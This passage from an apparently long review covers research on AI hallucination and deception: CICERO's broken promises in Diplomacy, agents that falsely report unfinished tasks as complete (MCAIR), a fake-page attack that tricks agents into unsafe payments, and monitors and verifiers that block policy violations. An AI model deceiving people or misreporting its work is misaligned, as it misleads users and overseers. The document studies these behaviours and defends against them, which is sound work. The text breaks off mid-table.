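Thirty-three people played two versions for 20 minutes each. In one, a single model worked from a long prompt. The other stored the facts and the lies in a "Structured Knowledge Tree". Each node of the tree holds one statement and records whether it is true, whether the player has learned it, and which other statements it contradicts. A statement becomes available only after the player has uncovered the one above it. Three copies of the model then produce each answer:

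1. The first copy compares the player's question with the available statements and picks the most relevant one, or none.
2. The second writes Gale's answer and works the chosen statement into it, whether it is a fact or a lie.
3. The third checks whether the answer clearly conveyed the statement. If it did, the game marks the statement as revealed and unlocks those below it.

Gale says that a scream was really the noise of old plumbing, which he was trying to fix that night. He also says he was working a night shift at the time. A player who gets both statements out of him can link them on the screen to expose the contradiction.

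With the tree, the share of answers that broke the story fell from 17.80% to 6.27%. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Type of error | Single model | With the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Alibi that the author did not write | 88 | 13 |
| Invented person, place or witness | 42 | 27 |
| Contradiction of the setting | 15 | 2 |
| Acceptance of the player's invention | 2 | 7 |
| Break in character | 5 | 0 |
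| All errors | 152 | 49 |

Most of the improvement is in alibis, which makes sense because the tree gives the model a ready-made lie. The single model's two errors of acceptance seem too few, given that ten players got a full confession out of it, in some cases by inventing evidence such as a GPS tracker. Rahmati and Zhao probably counted most of these as early disclosures. Nobody got a confession from the version with the tree.

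The tree controls what Gale reveals better than it controls what he adds. The third copy checks that the answer contains the chosen statement, but not that the rest belongs to the story, so an answer with an invented witness can still pass. The tree also introduced a new kind of false statement. When the chosen statement has little to do with the question, the model still has to include it, and sometimes does so by having Gale claim that the detective brought it up.

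The experiment does not isolate the tree's effect, because the two versions also told different stories and the version with the tree had an on-screen board showing players which clues were still missing. Rahmati and Zhao suspect that the board made players less inclined to try tricks.

Players gave the two versions similar ratings for memory and consistency, although one departed from the story almost three times as often. They had not read the script, so they could not tell an invented alibi from a scripted lie.

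### Comparing promises with orders

CICERO, Meta's Diplomacy system, has no script of permitted lies, but its orders show whether it kept its promises. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* compared its promises with its orders in 24 games from 2024. Each game had two to four human players, and copies of CICERO controlled the other powers.

A parser first translated messages into abstract meaning representation, a formal notation for the concepts in a sentence and how they relate. If Germany agrees to move its fleet from the Skagerrak to Sweden, for example, the result is a "move" concept linked to the fleet, its starting point and its destination. The program then looks for this move in Germany's orders. A promised action *a* counts as a broken commitment if

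*a* ∉ *A*,

where *A* is the set of orders that the player finally submits. Agreeing to another player's proposal counts as a promise too.

| Sender | Recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICERO | Person | 6,960 | 53 | 0.8% |
| CICERO | CICERO | 13,319 | 77 | 0.6% |
| Person | CICERO | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| Person | Person | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

The paper concludes that people are more deceptive than CICERO. People broke about twice as many commitments per message, but in an average game each copy of CICERO sent about twice as many messages as each person. Each copy of CICERO therefore broke almost as many commitments per game as each person, 1.3 compared with 1.4.

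The detector also makes many errors. In a sample of 4,792 messages, it caught 20 of the 28 that experts considered lies and wrongly flagged 19 others. If that holds for all the games, about half of the broken commitments in the table are false alarms. In one case, Italy agreed to retreat to Budapest if another player forced its unit out of Serbia. The parser took this as a promise to move to Serbia, so Italy appeared to break its word. The detector misses false offers of alliance because they do not mention a specific move. The published accuracy figures do not separate CICERO's messages from people's, so some of the difference between CICERO and people could come from how well the parser handles each group's messages.

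### The dispute over CICERO's honesty

Researchers disagree about what CICERO's broken promises show. Meta's team, posting as MetaAI_Official in an online Q&A, said that CICERO may change its mind about its moves but does not intentionally lie to mislead opponents.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) reject this defense in *AI Deception*. In one game, CICERO played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would help if anyone invaded the North Sea, and afterwards told Germany that it was ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They argue that CICERO cannot simply have changed its mind, because it had already planned the attack when it promised to help England.

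The order of the messages rules out a single change of plan, but not several. CICERO replans with every message, so it could have switched to defending England and then back again. The promise may also have had no plan behind it. *We need to talk about Cicero* points out that CICERO reasoned about dialogue only in terms of the current turn, and argues that this left a loophole in Meta's rule against backstabbing. If the promise to England concerned a later turn, CICERO probably had no plan for that turn that the promise could match or contradict.

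Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs to achieve some goal other than the truth, and do not require intent. By that standard, a system could deceive people even if each promise matched its plan at the time, as long as the broken promises formed a pattern that helped it win. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* likewise counts an unannounced change of plan as deception, because the other player still relies on the promise. Meta's denial is about intention, so both sides could be right about many of the same messages. The charge of premeditation, however, depends on what CICERO was planning when it wrote to England.

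Jonathan May, a co-author of *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, offers a third explanation in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024). He says CICERO's messages are "garbage" that repeats what Diplomacy players have said before and does not reflect what CICERO is doing. His team had CICERO play 180 games against copies of itself. Copies that sent normal messages did not do significantly better than copies that sent random messages from old games. This is good evidence that CICERO does not need its messages to win, but it does not show that they are unrelated to its plans.

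Meta's ratings, described in the previous section, suggest that the messages and the plan were weakly connected. Messages fit the plan somewhat more often when the language model received the plan, but most fit even when it did not.

May's explanation works best for small talk. After a ten-minute outage, CICERO told another player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues call this a bald-faced lie that may have won the player's trust. But CICERO's plans cover only moves in the game, so it more likely imitated an excuse from its training data than chose one to gain trust.

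A record of CICERO's plan at the time of each message would help settle the dispute. If CICERO was lying, the plan would already contradict the promise, whereas if it changed its mind, the plan would match at first and change later. To test whether its messages depend on the plan, researchers could give the language model a different plan and check whether it makes the same promise. May and his colleagues logged CICERO's intended moves, but used the log to measure how often other players persuaded it to change its moves.

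### When the record is not enough

Orders reveal little about intentions, as people's own accounts of their lies show. In the 2024 games, human players marked each message they sent as true, false or neutral. In a sample of 1,611 messages, the senders marked 75 as lies. Experts who reviewed the messages marked 16 as lies, only three of which the senders had also marked.

Some of the disagreement is easy to explain, since a player can lie about an alliance without promising any move. Other cases are unclear. One player, as France, agreed to keep Burgundy empty, marked the message as true and then moved there. The player may have changed plans or labeled the message wrongly, and the orders would look the same either way. Conversely, a player who makes a false promise but later decides to keep it looks honest in the record.

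The recipients could not tell either. They suspected 162 of the 2,276 messages from other people, but only five of these were among the 45 the senders had marked as lies.

A language model may also have misread its prompt. When a model contradicts a card it has seen, or a software agent reports unfinished work as done, the output alone may not show whether the model had the facts right. A researcher can ask the model about the card in private, where it has nothing to gain from lying. A wrong answer suggests a misreading. A correct answer makes a lie more likely but does not prove it, because models can get a fact right when asked directly and wrong in the middle of another task, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did with the rules of *battlebrushes*.

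## Checking agents that work in software systems

A chess program rejects every illegal move, but a company's software often carries out actions that the company forbids. An airline's booking system, for example, may cancel any reservation when it receives a valid command. The rule that customers can cancel only within 24 hours of booking may appear only in a policy document in the agent's prompt.

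In a software system, the state is a file tree, a database or a set of permissions. The agent acts by calling *tools*, which are functions such as `cancel_reservation`. Code enforces some of the rules, for example by refusing a reservation number that does not exist. It does not enforce the written policy unless somebody adds a check, so a successful call can still be a rule error.

### Four errors in a refund

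Suppose that an agent handles refunds for an online shop. It could make these four errors:

| Error | Example | How a program can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented tool or button | The agent calls `refund_by_email`, which does not exist | Look for the name in the list of tools |
| Misread result | The order's status is "delivered", but the agent tells the customer that the parcel is on its way | Compare the message with the returned status |
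| Assumed precondition | The agent pays a refund as if it had confirmed the customer's identity, but it never did | Search the log for an earlier identity check |
| False report of success | The refund call returns an error, but the agent writes that it has sent the money | Compare the report with the result of the call |

The invented tool usually does the least harm because the call fails and the agent gets an error message. The assumed precondition is more dangerous because the refund goes through and the result shows no sign of a problem.

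### Finding the step that went wrong

*AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, January 2026) tested whether models can find the source of an agent's error. It used 693 trajectories, which are step-by-step records of an agent's reasoning, actions and results, and 443 of them contain a hallucination. The source is the earliest step whose correction would have led to the right result.

The taxonomy has five categories, divided into 14 subcategories. The last column gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of 13 models at this task.

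| Category | Trajectories | What it covers | Faulty step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 67 | Invented facts or unsuitable subgoals in the plan | 25.4% |
| Retrieval | 82 | Bad searches, false search results, wrong summaries | 45.1% |
| Reasoning | 118 | Factual, mathematical, scientific or general mistakes | 64.4% |
| Human interaction | 73 | False information from the user | 50.7% |
| Tool use | 103 | Missing or needless calls, wrong arguments, calls that conflict | 14.6% |
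| All | 443 | | 41.1% |

In one planning case, the agent had to name the publisher of a paper. It guessed "Elsevier" in its first step and wrote the guess into its plan. Later searches did not confirm the guess, but the agent still gave it as the answer. Qwen3-32B attributed the error to the fourth step, where the agent stated the wrong answer, rather than to the initial guess.

Tool-use errors were the hardest to locate. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model in this category, found 19.4% of them, while random guessing would find 7.2%. In one case, an agent called `releaseBrakePedal` when the task didn't require it, and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged that the whole trajectory contained no hallucinations. Liu and colleagues suggest that models have trouble tracking the environment's state from one call to the next. A program could track it by replaying the calls on a copy of the system.

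*AgentHallu* counts a trajectory as hallucinated if its final result is wrong, so some of its tool-use cases, such as needless calls, are closer to planning errors than to false claims.

The scores also understate how well models would do on ordinary trajectories, because the researchers removed the easy cases, meaning every trajectory on which four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had agreed. Human annotators initially agreed on the faulty step only 77.9% of the time. GPT-5 found 32.7% of the faulty steps when it read the whole trajectory at once and 42.7% when it judged one step at a time, which used more than three times as many tokens.

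Newer models still have difficulty detecting such errors. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) inserted invented premises, faulty tool calls and misread results into real trajectories. They tested whether 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, could tell the altered trajectories from intact ones. The best score was 72.4% in English and 64.6% in Chinese. Answering "uncertain" every time would have scored 50%.

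### Reports of work that was not done

Many users read only an agent's final message. In *MCAIR* (October 2026), Xu, Song and colleagues studied how often these messages falsely present a task as complete. For example, an agent that cannot open a file it was supposed to summarize may summarize a similar document it found elsewhere. The researchers count this as a false report unless the agent mentions the substitution.

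They ran two small open-weight models with three different prompts. The table gives the share of usable runs that ended in a false report of completion.

| Model | Prompt urges it not to give up | Neutral prompt | Prompt asks it to report failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 80.9% | 73.6% | 33.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 57.9% | 57.9% | 37.7% |

Most of the tasks were impossible by design, because the file was missing or the download did not work. The rates therefore mainly measure what these models report after a failure, and they would be much lower if most tasks succeeded. A plain request to report failures cut Qwen's rate by more than half, even though it gave the model no new information about the task.

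Xu and colleagues do not call these reports deception, because a log does not reveal intent. They trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations to estimate the risk of a false report during a run. When the estimated risk was high, the agent had to review its log before continuing. With the prompt that urges persistence, this lowered the rate of false reports to 19.7% for Qwen and 18.4% for Gemma. The main comparison is with other prompts rather than with reviews at fixed intervals, so it is unclear how much the classifier contributed.

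### When a false belief unlocks an action

An attacker can exploit an assumed precondition without giving the agent any instructions. Suppose an agent may pay only approved suppliers, and a fraudulent web page imitates one of those suppliers' pages. If the agent concludes that the page is genuine, it will pay. A filter for malicious instructions won't catch the page, because it contains none.

*Hallucination as Exploit* (Zhang, Zheng and Yang, May 2026) describes this problem and names it *hallucination-to-action conversion*. An unsupported claim takes the place of a required precondition and so changes what the system executes. In the paper's tests, a defense that consisted only of safety instructions in the prompt let through 51.0% of the unsafe actions in tasks where the attacker had planted instructions, and 85.7% in tasks that relied on a false belief.

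Their own defense requires evidence for each precondition:

1. The model proposes an action, such as clicking a button labeled "Pay".
2. A list written in advance gives the preconditions for that type of action. For a click, a button with this label must exist at this position, it must fit the user's task, and it must come from a safe source.
3. Separate programs look for evidence in the page's code, in the text visible in the screenshot, and in the description of the page that browsers provide for screen readers. They issue a certificate for each fact they can confirm, which records where the fact came from and how far to trust that source.
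4. A gate allows the action only if certificates cover every precondition. Otherwise it asks for confirmation or blocks the action. The model's own statements never count as evidence.

Zhang and colleagues audited 500 tasks and found 1,103 unsupported claims on which the safety of an action depended. All 1,103 led to unsafe actions without a defense, 547 did with safety instructions in the prompt, and none did with the gate. The last result mostly follows from the design, since the gate blocks anything without a certificate.

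A more informative test is whether an attacker can fool the programs that issue the certificates. At first, 15% of 1,500 attacks on them got an unsafe action through the gate. After four fixes, none of 1,700 did. In a separate test on 200 complete tasks, the gate stopped all 140 unsafe ones and allowed all 60 legitimate ones. But when it relied on a single source of evidence, 40% of the attacks through false beliefs succeeded. In another stress test, 428 of 600 attacks that manipulated a page's metadata and structure got past the parser, so the absence of successful attacks after the fixes applies only to the kinds of attack that the researchers had prepared for.

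Zhang and colleagues also give an upper bound on the remaining risk:

P(false claim unlocks the action) ≤ P(list omits a precondition) + P(software bug bypasses the gate) + Σ P(false certificate for *p*)

The sum covers each precondition *p* that lacks support. The bound is loose because an attacker has to obtain a false certificate for every one of these preconditions. The first term may be the largest in practice. When GPT-5.4 wrote the lists for 12 new tools, it included only 46% of the preconditions that experts had defined. Further repair and an expert's review raised this to 100% and took the expert less than a minute per tool.

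### Comparing the final database

A simpler check ignores the agent's steps and looks only at the result. The best-known example is τ-bench (tau-bench), a set of customer-service tasks that the company Sierra released in June 2024. The test works like this:

1. The agent receives a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database of orders or reservations.
2. Another language model plays a customer with a request.
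3. After the conversation, a program compares the database with the one that the correct actions would have produced. The agent passes if they are identical.

The original version also searched the agent's replies for information the customer had to receive, as *Lost in Simulation* (2026) explains. A later version, τ²-bench, checks statements in ordinary language as well as the database, according to *PolicyGuide* (2026).

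The current version, Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, came out in March 2026. It adds voice conversations and a set of banking tasks in which the agent has to find the relevant policy among 698 documents. At release, the best model, GPT-5.2, completed about 25% of the banking tasks. It completed only 40% when given exactly the documents it needed, so most of its failures did not come from failing to find the right documents. A later Sierra update that discusses Claude Opus 4.7 implies a best score of about 37%, and newer models may do better.

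The expected database can be wrong. The March release corrected some older tasks whose expected actions were mistaken. An audit at Amazon had found many of these tasks. An agent that followed the policy on them could have failed the test.

The comparison also misses rule errors that leave no trace in the final state. If an agent pays a refund before confirming the customer's identity, the database may look the same as if it had confirmed the identity first. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) cites a study of τ²-bench's airline tasks in which 8% to 17% of the calls that changed the database broke the policy even though the final state was correct. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) notes that ToolSandbox, another benchmark, also checks for intermediate milestones and forbidden events, so it can catch some of these errors.

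A company with real customers has no expected database to compare with, so it often uses a language model to judge the conversation. Im tested this substitute on 2,160 τ²-bench conversations. When the judge assessed a conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the database comparison only 56.2% of the time. In 11 conversations, people confirmed that the agent had changed the database when the policy required it to refuse. The judge approved at least 10 of these conversations. One that it approved was a forbidden cancellation in which the agent was polite and the conversation went smoothly.

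A stronger judge approved six of the 11. When given the policy document, it rejected all 11 but also most of the conversations in which the agent had acted correctly.

Im compared these judges with a simple program that checks whether the task called for a change to the database and whether a change occurred. The program caught all 11 cases. However, it relies on the benchmark's answer about whether a change was called for, which a company would not have. It would also accept a refund of the wrong amount, as long as the task called for some change.

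### Rules over a sequence of events

A company that lacks the expected result can still check the order of events. Take the rule "no refund before identity is confirmed". Written precisely, it requires that for every refund call *r* there is an identity check *v* such that

*v* comes before *r*, *v*.customer = *r*.customer, and *v*.result = true.

Here is a log of an agent helping a customer named Lee:

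| Step | Call | Result | Customers confirmed so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `find_customer("Lee")` | C12 and C47 | none |
| 2 | `confirm_identity(C12)` | true | C12 |
| 3 | `get_order(881)` | belongs to C47, $60 | C12 |
| 4 | `refund(C47, $60)` | paid | C12 |
| 5 | `confirm_identity(C47)` | true | C12, C47 |

The program keeps a list of customers whose identity check returned true. At step 4, it looks for C47 in the list, finds only C12, and reports a violation. If it runs as a monitor, it does this before the payment and blocks the call, so the agent can confirm C47's identity and try again. Comparing the final database with the expected one would probably miss the error, because C47 has the right refund by the end.

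The same method can detect invented values. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) includes a rule that the amount of an airline refund must come from an earlier lookup of the same reservation. If the model makes up an amount, the monitor can't trace it to an earlier lookup, so it can block the payment without knowing the correct figure.

Blocking a bad action gives the agent no guidance on what to do instead. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews a τ-bench study in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues caution that this finding comes from a single study.

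### Verifying the plan before the first call

Soteria, which He, Desai and colleagues presented in November 2026, tries to solve this by checking a complete plan before the agent does anything. It works in four steps:

1. A language model translates the policy and the tool descriptions into formulas like the one for refunds, and people correct them. This took a few hours for each set of tasks and produced between 24 and 41 formulas.
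2. For each request, a model writes a plan in a small programming language. The plan gives the tool calls and the conditions for choosing between them.
3. Dafny, a program that proves properties of software, checks that every call meets its preconditions, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the policy. If a check fails, the model gets the reason and can revise the plan up to eight times.
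4. The agent carries out the task with the plan as a guide, while a monitor checks each call. If the monitor blocks a call, the plan shows what the agent can do next.

One of the paper's examples is a plan that looks up a reservation, calculates how many hours ago the customer made it, and cancels it if the answer is 24 or less. The policy also requires the agent to check that the customer has not already flown part of the trip. Dafny finds a path that reaches the cancellation without this check, so Soteria rejects the plan before the agent does anything to the reservation.

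A verifier that checks the agent's plan can also enforce steps that must follow an action. One rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. The verifier can reject any plan that omits this read, whereas a monitor that only approves or blocks the next call cannot guarantee that the agent will do it.

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, and on 43 office and file-handling tasks from the Toolathlon benchmark. The table gives the share of tasks each model completed without breaking a rule. "Other" is the same model's best result with no guardrail or with one of three existing guardrails.

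| Model | Airline, other | Airline, Soteria | Retail, other | Retail, Soteria | Toolathlon, other | Toolathlon, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% | 60.0% | 20.2% | 35.1% | 2.3% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% | 62.0% | 38.6% | 45.6% | 2.3% | 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% | 70.0% | 31.6% | 56.1% | 4.7% | 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% | 88.0% | 46.5% | 90.4% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

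Soteria had no rule violations in any of these tests, but its monitor enforces the same formulas that the researchers used to count violations. They also corrected some formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results. The gains in completed tasks are therefore better evidence that the method helps.

The monitor, rather than the verified plan, accounts for the lack of violations. With verified plans but no monitor, GPT-5.4-mini still broke a rule in 20% of the airline tasks, since an agent can depart from its plan. With the monitor, the share of tasks it completed without a violation rose from 50% to 60%.

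Without a guardrail, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of the Toolathlon tasks if violations are ignored, compared with 18.6% under Soteria. This suggests that the guardrail makes the agent less useful, although the paper concludes that safety and usefulness need not be traded off. Whether the added safety justifies completing fewer tasks depends on the rules. Paying a refund to the wrong person is a much more serious error than failing to reread a file that the agent wrote correctly.

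*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, June 2026) applied a similar idea to workflows, which are fixed sequences of instructions for an agent. It used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to describe what must be true before and after each step. Lean can then find a step that needs information no earlier step provides. Workflows that passed this check did 11.94% better on average than those that failed, on tasks such as fixing software or answering questions about research papers. A language model wrote all the workflows, so those that passed may also have been better written in other ways.

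The proof assumes that the model does each step correctly whenever the step's preconditions hold, and a hallucination breaks this assumption. Wang and colleagues therefore check the log after a run to find the step that failed. When a condition is stated only in ordinary language, they need a language model to judge it.

### Policies, logs and translations

Some policies lose their intended meaning when turned into formulas. A shop might allow late refunds for customers "in genuine hardship". A program can require the agent to record a decision about hardship before paying the refund, but it cannot check whether the decision was right. Soteria's formulas cover rules about changes to the system that appear in the record of tool calls. An agent could therefore obey all of them and still give a customer false information about the company's policy.

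A log can also omit something that happened. If Lee had confirmed her identity to a human colleague by phone, the monitor would find no identity check and would block a legitimate refund. Im found a similar problem in three safeguards that reviewed an agent's work before it changed the database. The safeguards used a summary of the evidence, and in the cases Im traced, they rejected valid requests because the summary had left out facts such as the order's status and the customer's authentication. The safeguards also did not significantly reduce forbidden changes.

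Mistakes in translating the policy are harder to notice. According to Dantas and colleagues, on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Suppose someone translates the refund rule but forgets the condition that both calls must concern the same customer. The formula still looks reasonable, but the identity check on C12 at step 2 now permits the refund to C47 at step 4. Dafny could prove that a plan obeys this formula, and the monitor would let the payment through. To catch such mistakes, people can test each formula on a few short logs whose correct verdicts they have already decided, including some with two customers of the same name.

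## Training models on the checker's verdicts

Developers can use a checker's verdicts to train the model as well as to block its actions. A monitor that blocks a bad refund doesn't change the model, so the model may attempt the same refund again.

### From verdicts to training

A checker can filter training examples. A model writes many answers, the checker rejects the wrong ones, and developers fine-tune a model to imitate the rest. A chess program can also write the examples itself, by pairing questions about a board with the right answers. In reinforcement learning, the checker's verdict becomes a numerical reward, and training makes answers with high rewards more likely.

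A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several replies to the same prompt and compares their rewards. The advantage of reply *i* is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − average reward in the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the rewards).

If two of four replies earn 1 and the other two earn −1, their advantages are +1 and −1. Training then raises the probability of every word in the first two replies and lowers it for every word in the other two.

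When only the move earns a reward, training can also reinforce false statements that accompany it. In the four-piece position from the first section, a model might write "Black's bishop is pinned, so my rook can safely take the pawn" and then capture on a5. The capture is a good move, but Black has no bishop. Rewarding the capture also makes the false sentence more likely. A reward for true statements would discourage that sentence, but a model could earn it by listing where the pieces stand and then playing a poor move.

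Filtering by the final answer has the same weakness. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) had Llama 4 Maverick reason about chess positions and kept the replies whose final answers were good enough. One of the replies they kept describes Black's king as exposed on e7, but the piece on that square is a pawn.

### Penalizing a false checkmate

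The way a reward combines several goals also matters. Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, trained Qwen3-14B to play chess, at first with a reward that added points for a legal move to points for a good one. The model learned to collect the easy points for legality, and its moves became worse than before reinforcement learning. The revised reward considers quality only if the move is legal:

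| Reply | Reward |
|---|---|
| Illegal move, unreadable reply or false claim of checkmate | −1 |
| Correct claim of checkmate | +1 |
| Any other legal move | exp(−*loss* ÷ 120) |

The *loss* is how much worse the move is than Stockfish's choice, in hundredths of a pawn. The best move earns a reward of 1, and a move with a loss of 120 earns 0.37. Partial credit helps because a right-or-wrong reward often gives every reply in a group the same score, and the model then learns nothing from that group. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) found that graded rewards from a chess network helped more than right-or-wrong ones.

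After fine-tuning on about 12,000 written explanations, Kshirsagar's model produced false claims of checkmate on 28 of 100 test boards, often with nearly the same justification for unrelated boards. Further training that replaced the written reasoning with internal vectors reduced the number to 19, and reinforcement learning then reduced it to zero. A separate run that kept the reasoning in words also reached zero.

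The reward gives its lowest score to a false claim of checkmate, so it targets this error directly, although Kshirsagar describes the improvement as a side effect that occurred without a dedicated signal against hallucination. The result is good evidence that training can remove one specific false statement, but weaker evidence about other errors. The final model still chose a legal move only 61% of the time.

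### Fewer illegal moves in the reasoning

Dionisopoulos and colleagues studied a broader range of errors with Qwen2.5 7B-Instruct. They fine-tuned the model on chess data, then used reinforcement learning to train it on four tasks: playing a good move, picking the best of five moves, picking the worst of five, and listing a piece's legal moves. The reward did not depend on whether the model's reasoning was true.

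They measured hallucination in 400 reasoning traces, the text a model writes before its answer. Llama 4 Maverick extracted the moves and piece locations each trace mentioned, and a chess engine checked them against the board. The table shows how often the mentioned moves were illegal, the share of final moves that were legal, and a rating of the reasoning from 1 to 10 that did not take factual accuracy into account.

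| Main fine-tuning data | Illegal moves in reasoning, before → after RL | Legal final moves, before → after RL | Reasoning quality, before → after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best moves | 52% → 17% | 55% → 98% | 5.0 → 2.2 |
| Lines of play | 52% → 12% | 52% → 93% | 4.9 → 5.1 |
| Best moves, then lines | 53% → 10% | 54% → 98% | 5.1 → 4.8 |

For comparison, the rate was 88% for the original Qwen model and 30% for the much larger gpt-oss-120b.

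Dionisopoulos and colleagues call the reduction a side effect of rewarding correct answers. The effect is fairly direct, because two of the four tasks reward the model for knowing which moves are legal.

The measure can also count a legitimate statement as false. If a trace contains a plan to move a pawn from a2 to a4 and then from a4 to a5, the engine rejects the second move because the pawn is still on a2. The same can happen with the opponent's replies. The researchers found few such cases when they reviewed the traces. If there were many, a model could lower its measured rate of false statements just by looking ahead less.

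A model can also mention fewer illegal moves without understanding the board any better. In one small reinforcement learning run that trained a model only to play moves, the share of illegal moves in its reasoning fell from 67% to 24%, but the moves it played got worse. Their average score fell from 0.63 to 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the worst legal move and 1 is the best. Random legal moves would score about 0.52. By the end, 55% of the model's moves were trivial, such as pushing a pawn at the edge of the board, up from 4% before training. Edge-pawn moves are usually legal, so a model that mostly discusses them will seldom mention an illegal one. The model also got worse at listing a piece's legal moves.

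The larger runs did better. Dionisopoulos and colleagues also asked short factual questions about the board, which earned no reward during reinforcement learning. The model trained first on best moves and then on lines improved from 59.3% to 82.3% on these questions, so it did get better at reading positions.

### Single moves and lines of play

The two main kinds of fine-tuning data give moves without explaining them. One pairs each board with the engine's best move. The other gives four to six moves of best play, alternating between the sides, followed by the resulting change in the engine's evaluation.

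Both kinds led to strong play. The model trained mainly on single moves chose somewhat better moves by itself (an average of 0.82 on the same scale, compared with 0.75 for the model trained on lines), but its reasoning often had little to do with them. In one trace, it considers moving the king to f2 and making its rooks more active, then plays b2b3, which it had not mentioned. The model trained on lines mostly chose moves that followed from its reasoning.

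Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that training on lines of play teaches a model how positions change, which it can then use in its reasoning. A model trained on single moves may choose its move first and then rationalize it in weak prose. The study doesn't test either explanation directly.

The contrast is also less clear in the smaller runs. In models fine-tuned on a quarter as much data, reinforcement learning lowered the quality rating from 4.6 to 2.1 with single moves alone and from 4.2 to 2.4 with lines alone. The rating averages faithfulness (whether the answer fits the reasoning) with two other qualities, so faithfulness may have fallen less. Another language model gave the ratings, and its faithfulness scores correlated at 0.68 with one expert's and 0.43 with another's. All the trained models started from the same Qwen model, so the advantage of lines still needs testing on other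 models.

### Rewarding the steps as well

A more direct way to improve the reasoning is to check it during training. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, using a method they call verifiable process supervision. They first fine-tuned models on 10,000 traces written from a template. Each trace lists three moves with the likely continuation, an evaluation and a win rate for each, includes any capture, check or checkmate, and ends with the best move.

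During reinforcement learning, a program finds these claims by their wording and compares them with Stockfish's stored analysis. The fixed template removes the need for a language model to interpret the text. The total reward is

*R* = *R*(format) + *R*(move) + λ × Σ *w*ₖ*r*ₖ.

*R*(move) is a chess network's estimate of the chance of winning after the chosen move. Each *r*ₖ is a score from 0 to 1 for one of seven kinds of claim. The coefficient λ sets how much the reasoning counts and was 1 in the experiments. The weights *w*ₖ add up to 1 and shift during training toward the kinds of claim the model still gets wrong.

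A claim about a capture scores 1 only if it names the right piece and square. A stated win rate gets full credit if it is within 0.1 percentage points of Stockfish's, and the credit then falls steadily to zero at an error of 10 points, so an error of 5 points scores about 0.5. A missing claim scores 0, so the model can't gain by leaving out difficult claims. One of the seven scores is for consistency, which requires the model to choose the move it gave the highest win rate.

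| Model and training | Best move found | Captures correct | Checks correct | Choice fits stated win rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuning only | 21.2% | 39.9% | 65.1% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, reward for the move | 53.4% | 21.5% | 93.6% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, reward for move and steps | 53.6% | 61.5% | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, fine-tuning only | 21.5% | 46.3% | 67.7% | 97.8% |
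| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, reward for the move | 54.1% | 12.0% | 44.1% | 31.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, reward for move and steps | 54.5% | 52.3% | 99.6% | 98.5% |

Rewarding the steps made the reasoning much more accurate without making the choice of moves worse. Rewarding only the move made both models better at chess but worse at describing captures. Kim and colleagues write that nearly 70% of the Llama model's choices contradicted its own analysis. That figure may be too high, because their scoring also gives the worst mark to traces with missing or degenerate reasoning.

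Capture accuracy fell here, whereas Dionisopoulos and colleagues found that a reward for answers reduced errors in the reasoning. The results may differ because the two studies measured different statements. A model has to produce a legal move to earn a reward, but it can capture on a5 without stating which piece is there. Perhaps a reward for answers improves the statements that a good answer requires, while the others can get worse. Qwen's improvement on checks would fit this explanation, since a check is often the solution to a puzzle, but the Llama model got worse at checks too.

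Even with a direct reward, Qwen described captures correctly only 61.5% of the time, although the captured piece is in the prompt.

Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in arithmetic word problems with a much smaller Qwen model. Rewarding only the final answer raised accuracy from 44.6% to 76.0%, but the share of answers that matched the conclusion of the reasoning fell from 82.1% to 62.1%. With rewards for the steps, accuracy was 76.3% and the share of matching answers was 88.9%.

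Another version of the model, rewarded according to GPT-4o-mini's ratings of its reasoning, learned to think out loud and question itself, perhaps because GPT-4o-mini rated this style as careful work. Two other language models preferred the reasoning from the program-checked version, but they graded qualities such as clarity and completeness, not accuracy.

### Training on the board before the commentary

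Free commentary follows no template that would let a program extract its claims. In *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation*, Kim, Sheng and colleagues (2026) instead added board tasks to the training, with answers computed from the rules. The most useful tasks were predicting the position after a move and naming a legal move. With boards shown as text diagrams, these tasks raised Qwen3-14B's rate of finding the best move from 20.6% to 22.6%. Tripling the number of best-move examples had about the same effect (22.2%). Simpler reading tasks, such as counting pieces or copying out a row, helped less.

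The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B to write commentary and tested it on 50 examples. A language model with chess tools checked the trained model's claims, much as in ACT-Eval.

| Training | Error rate with FEN | Error rate with diagrams |
|---|---|---|
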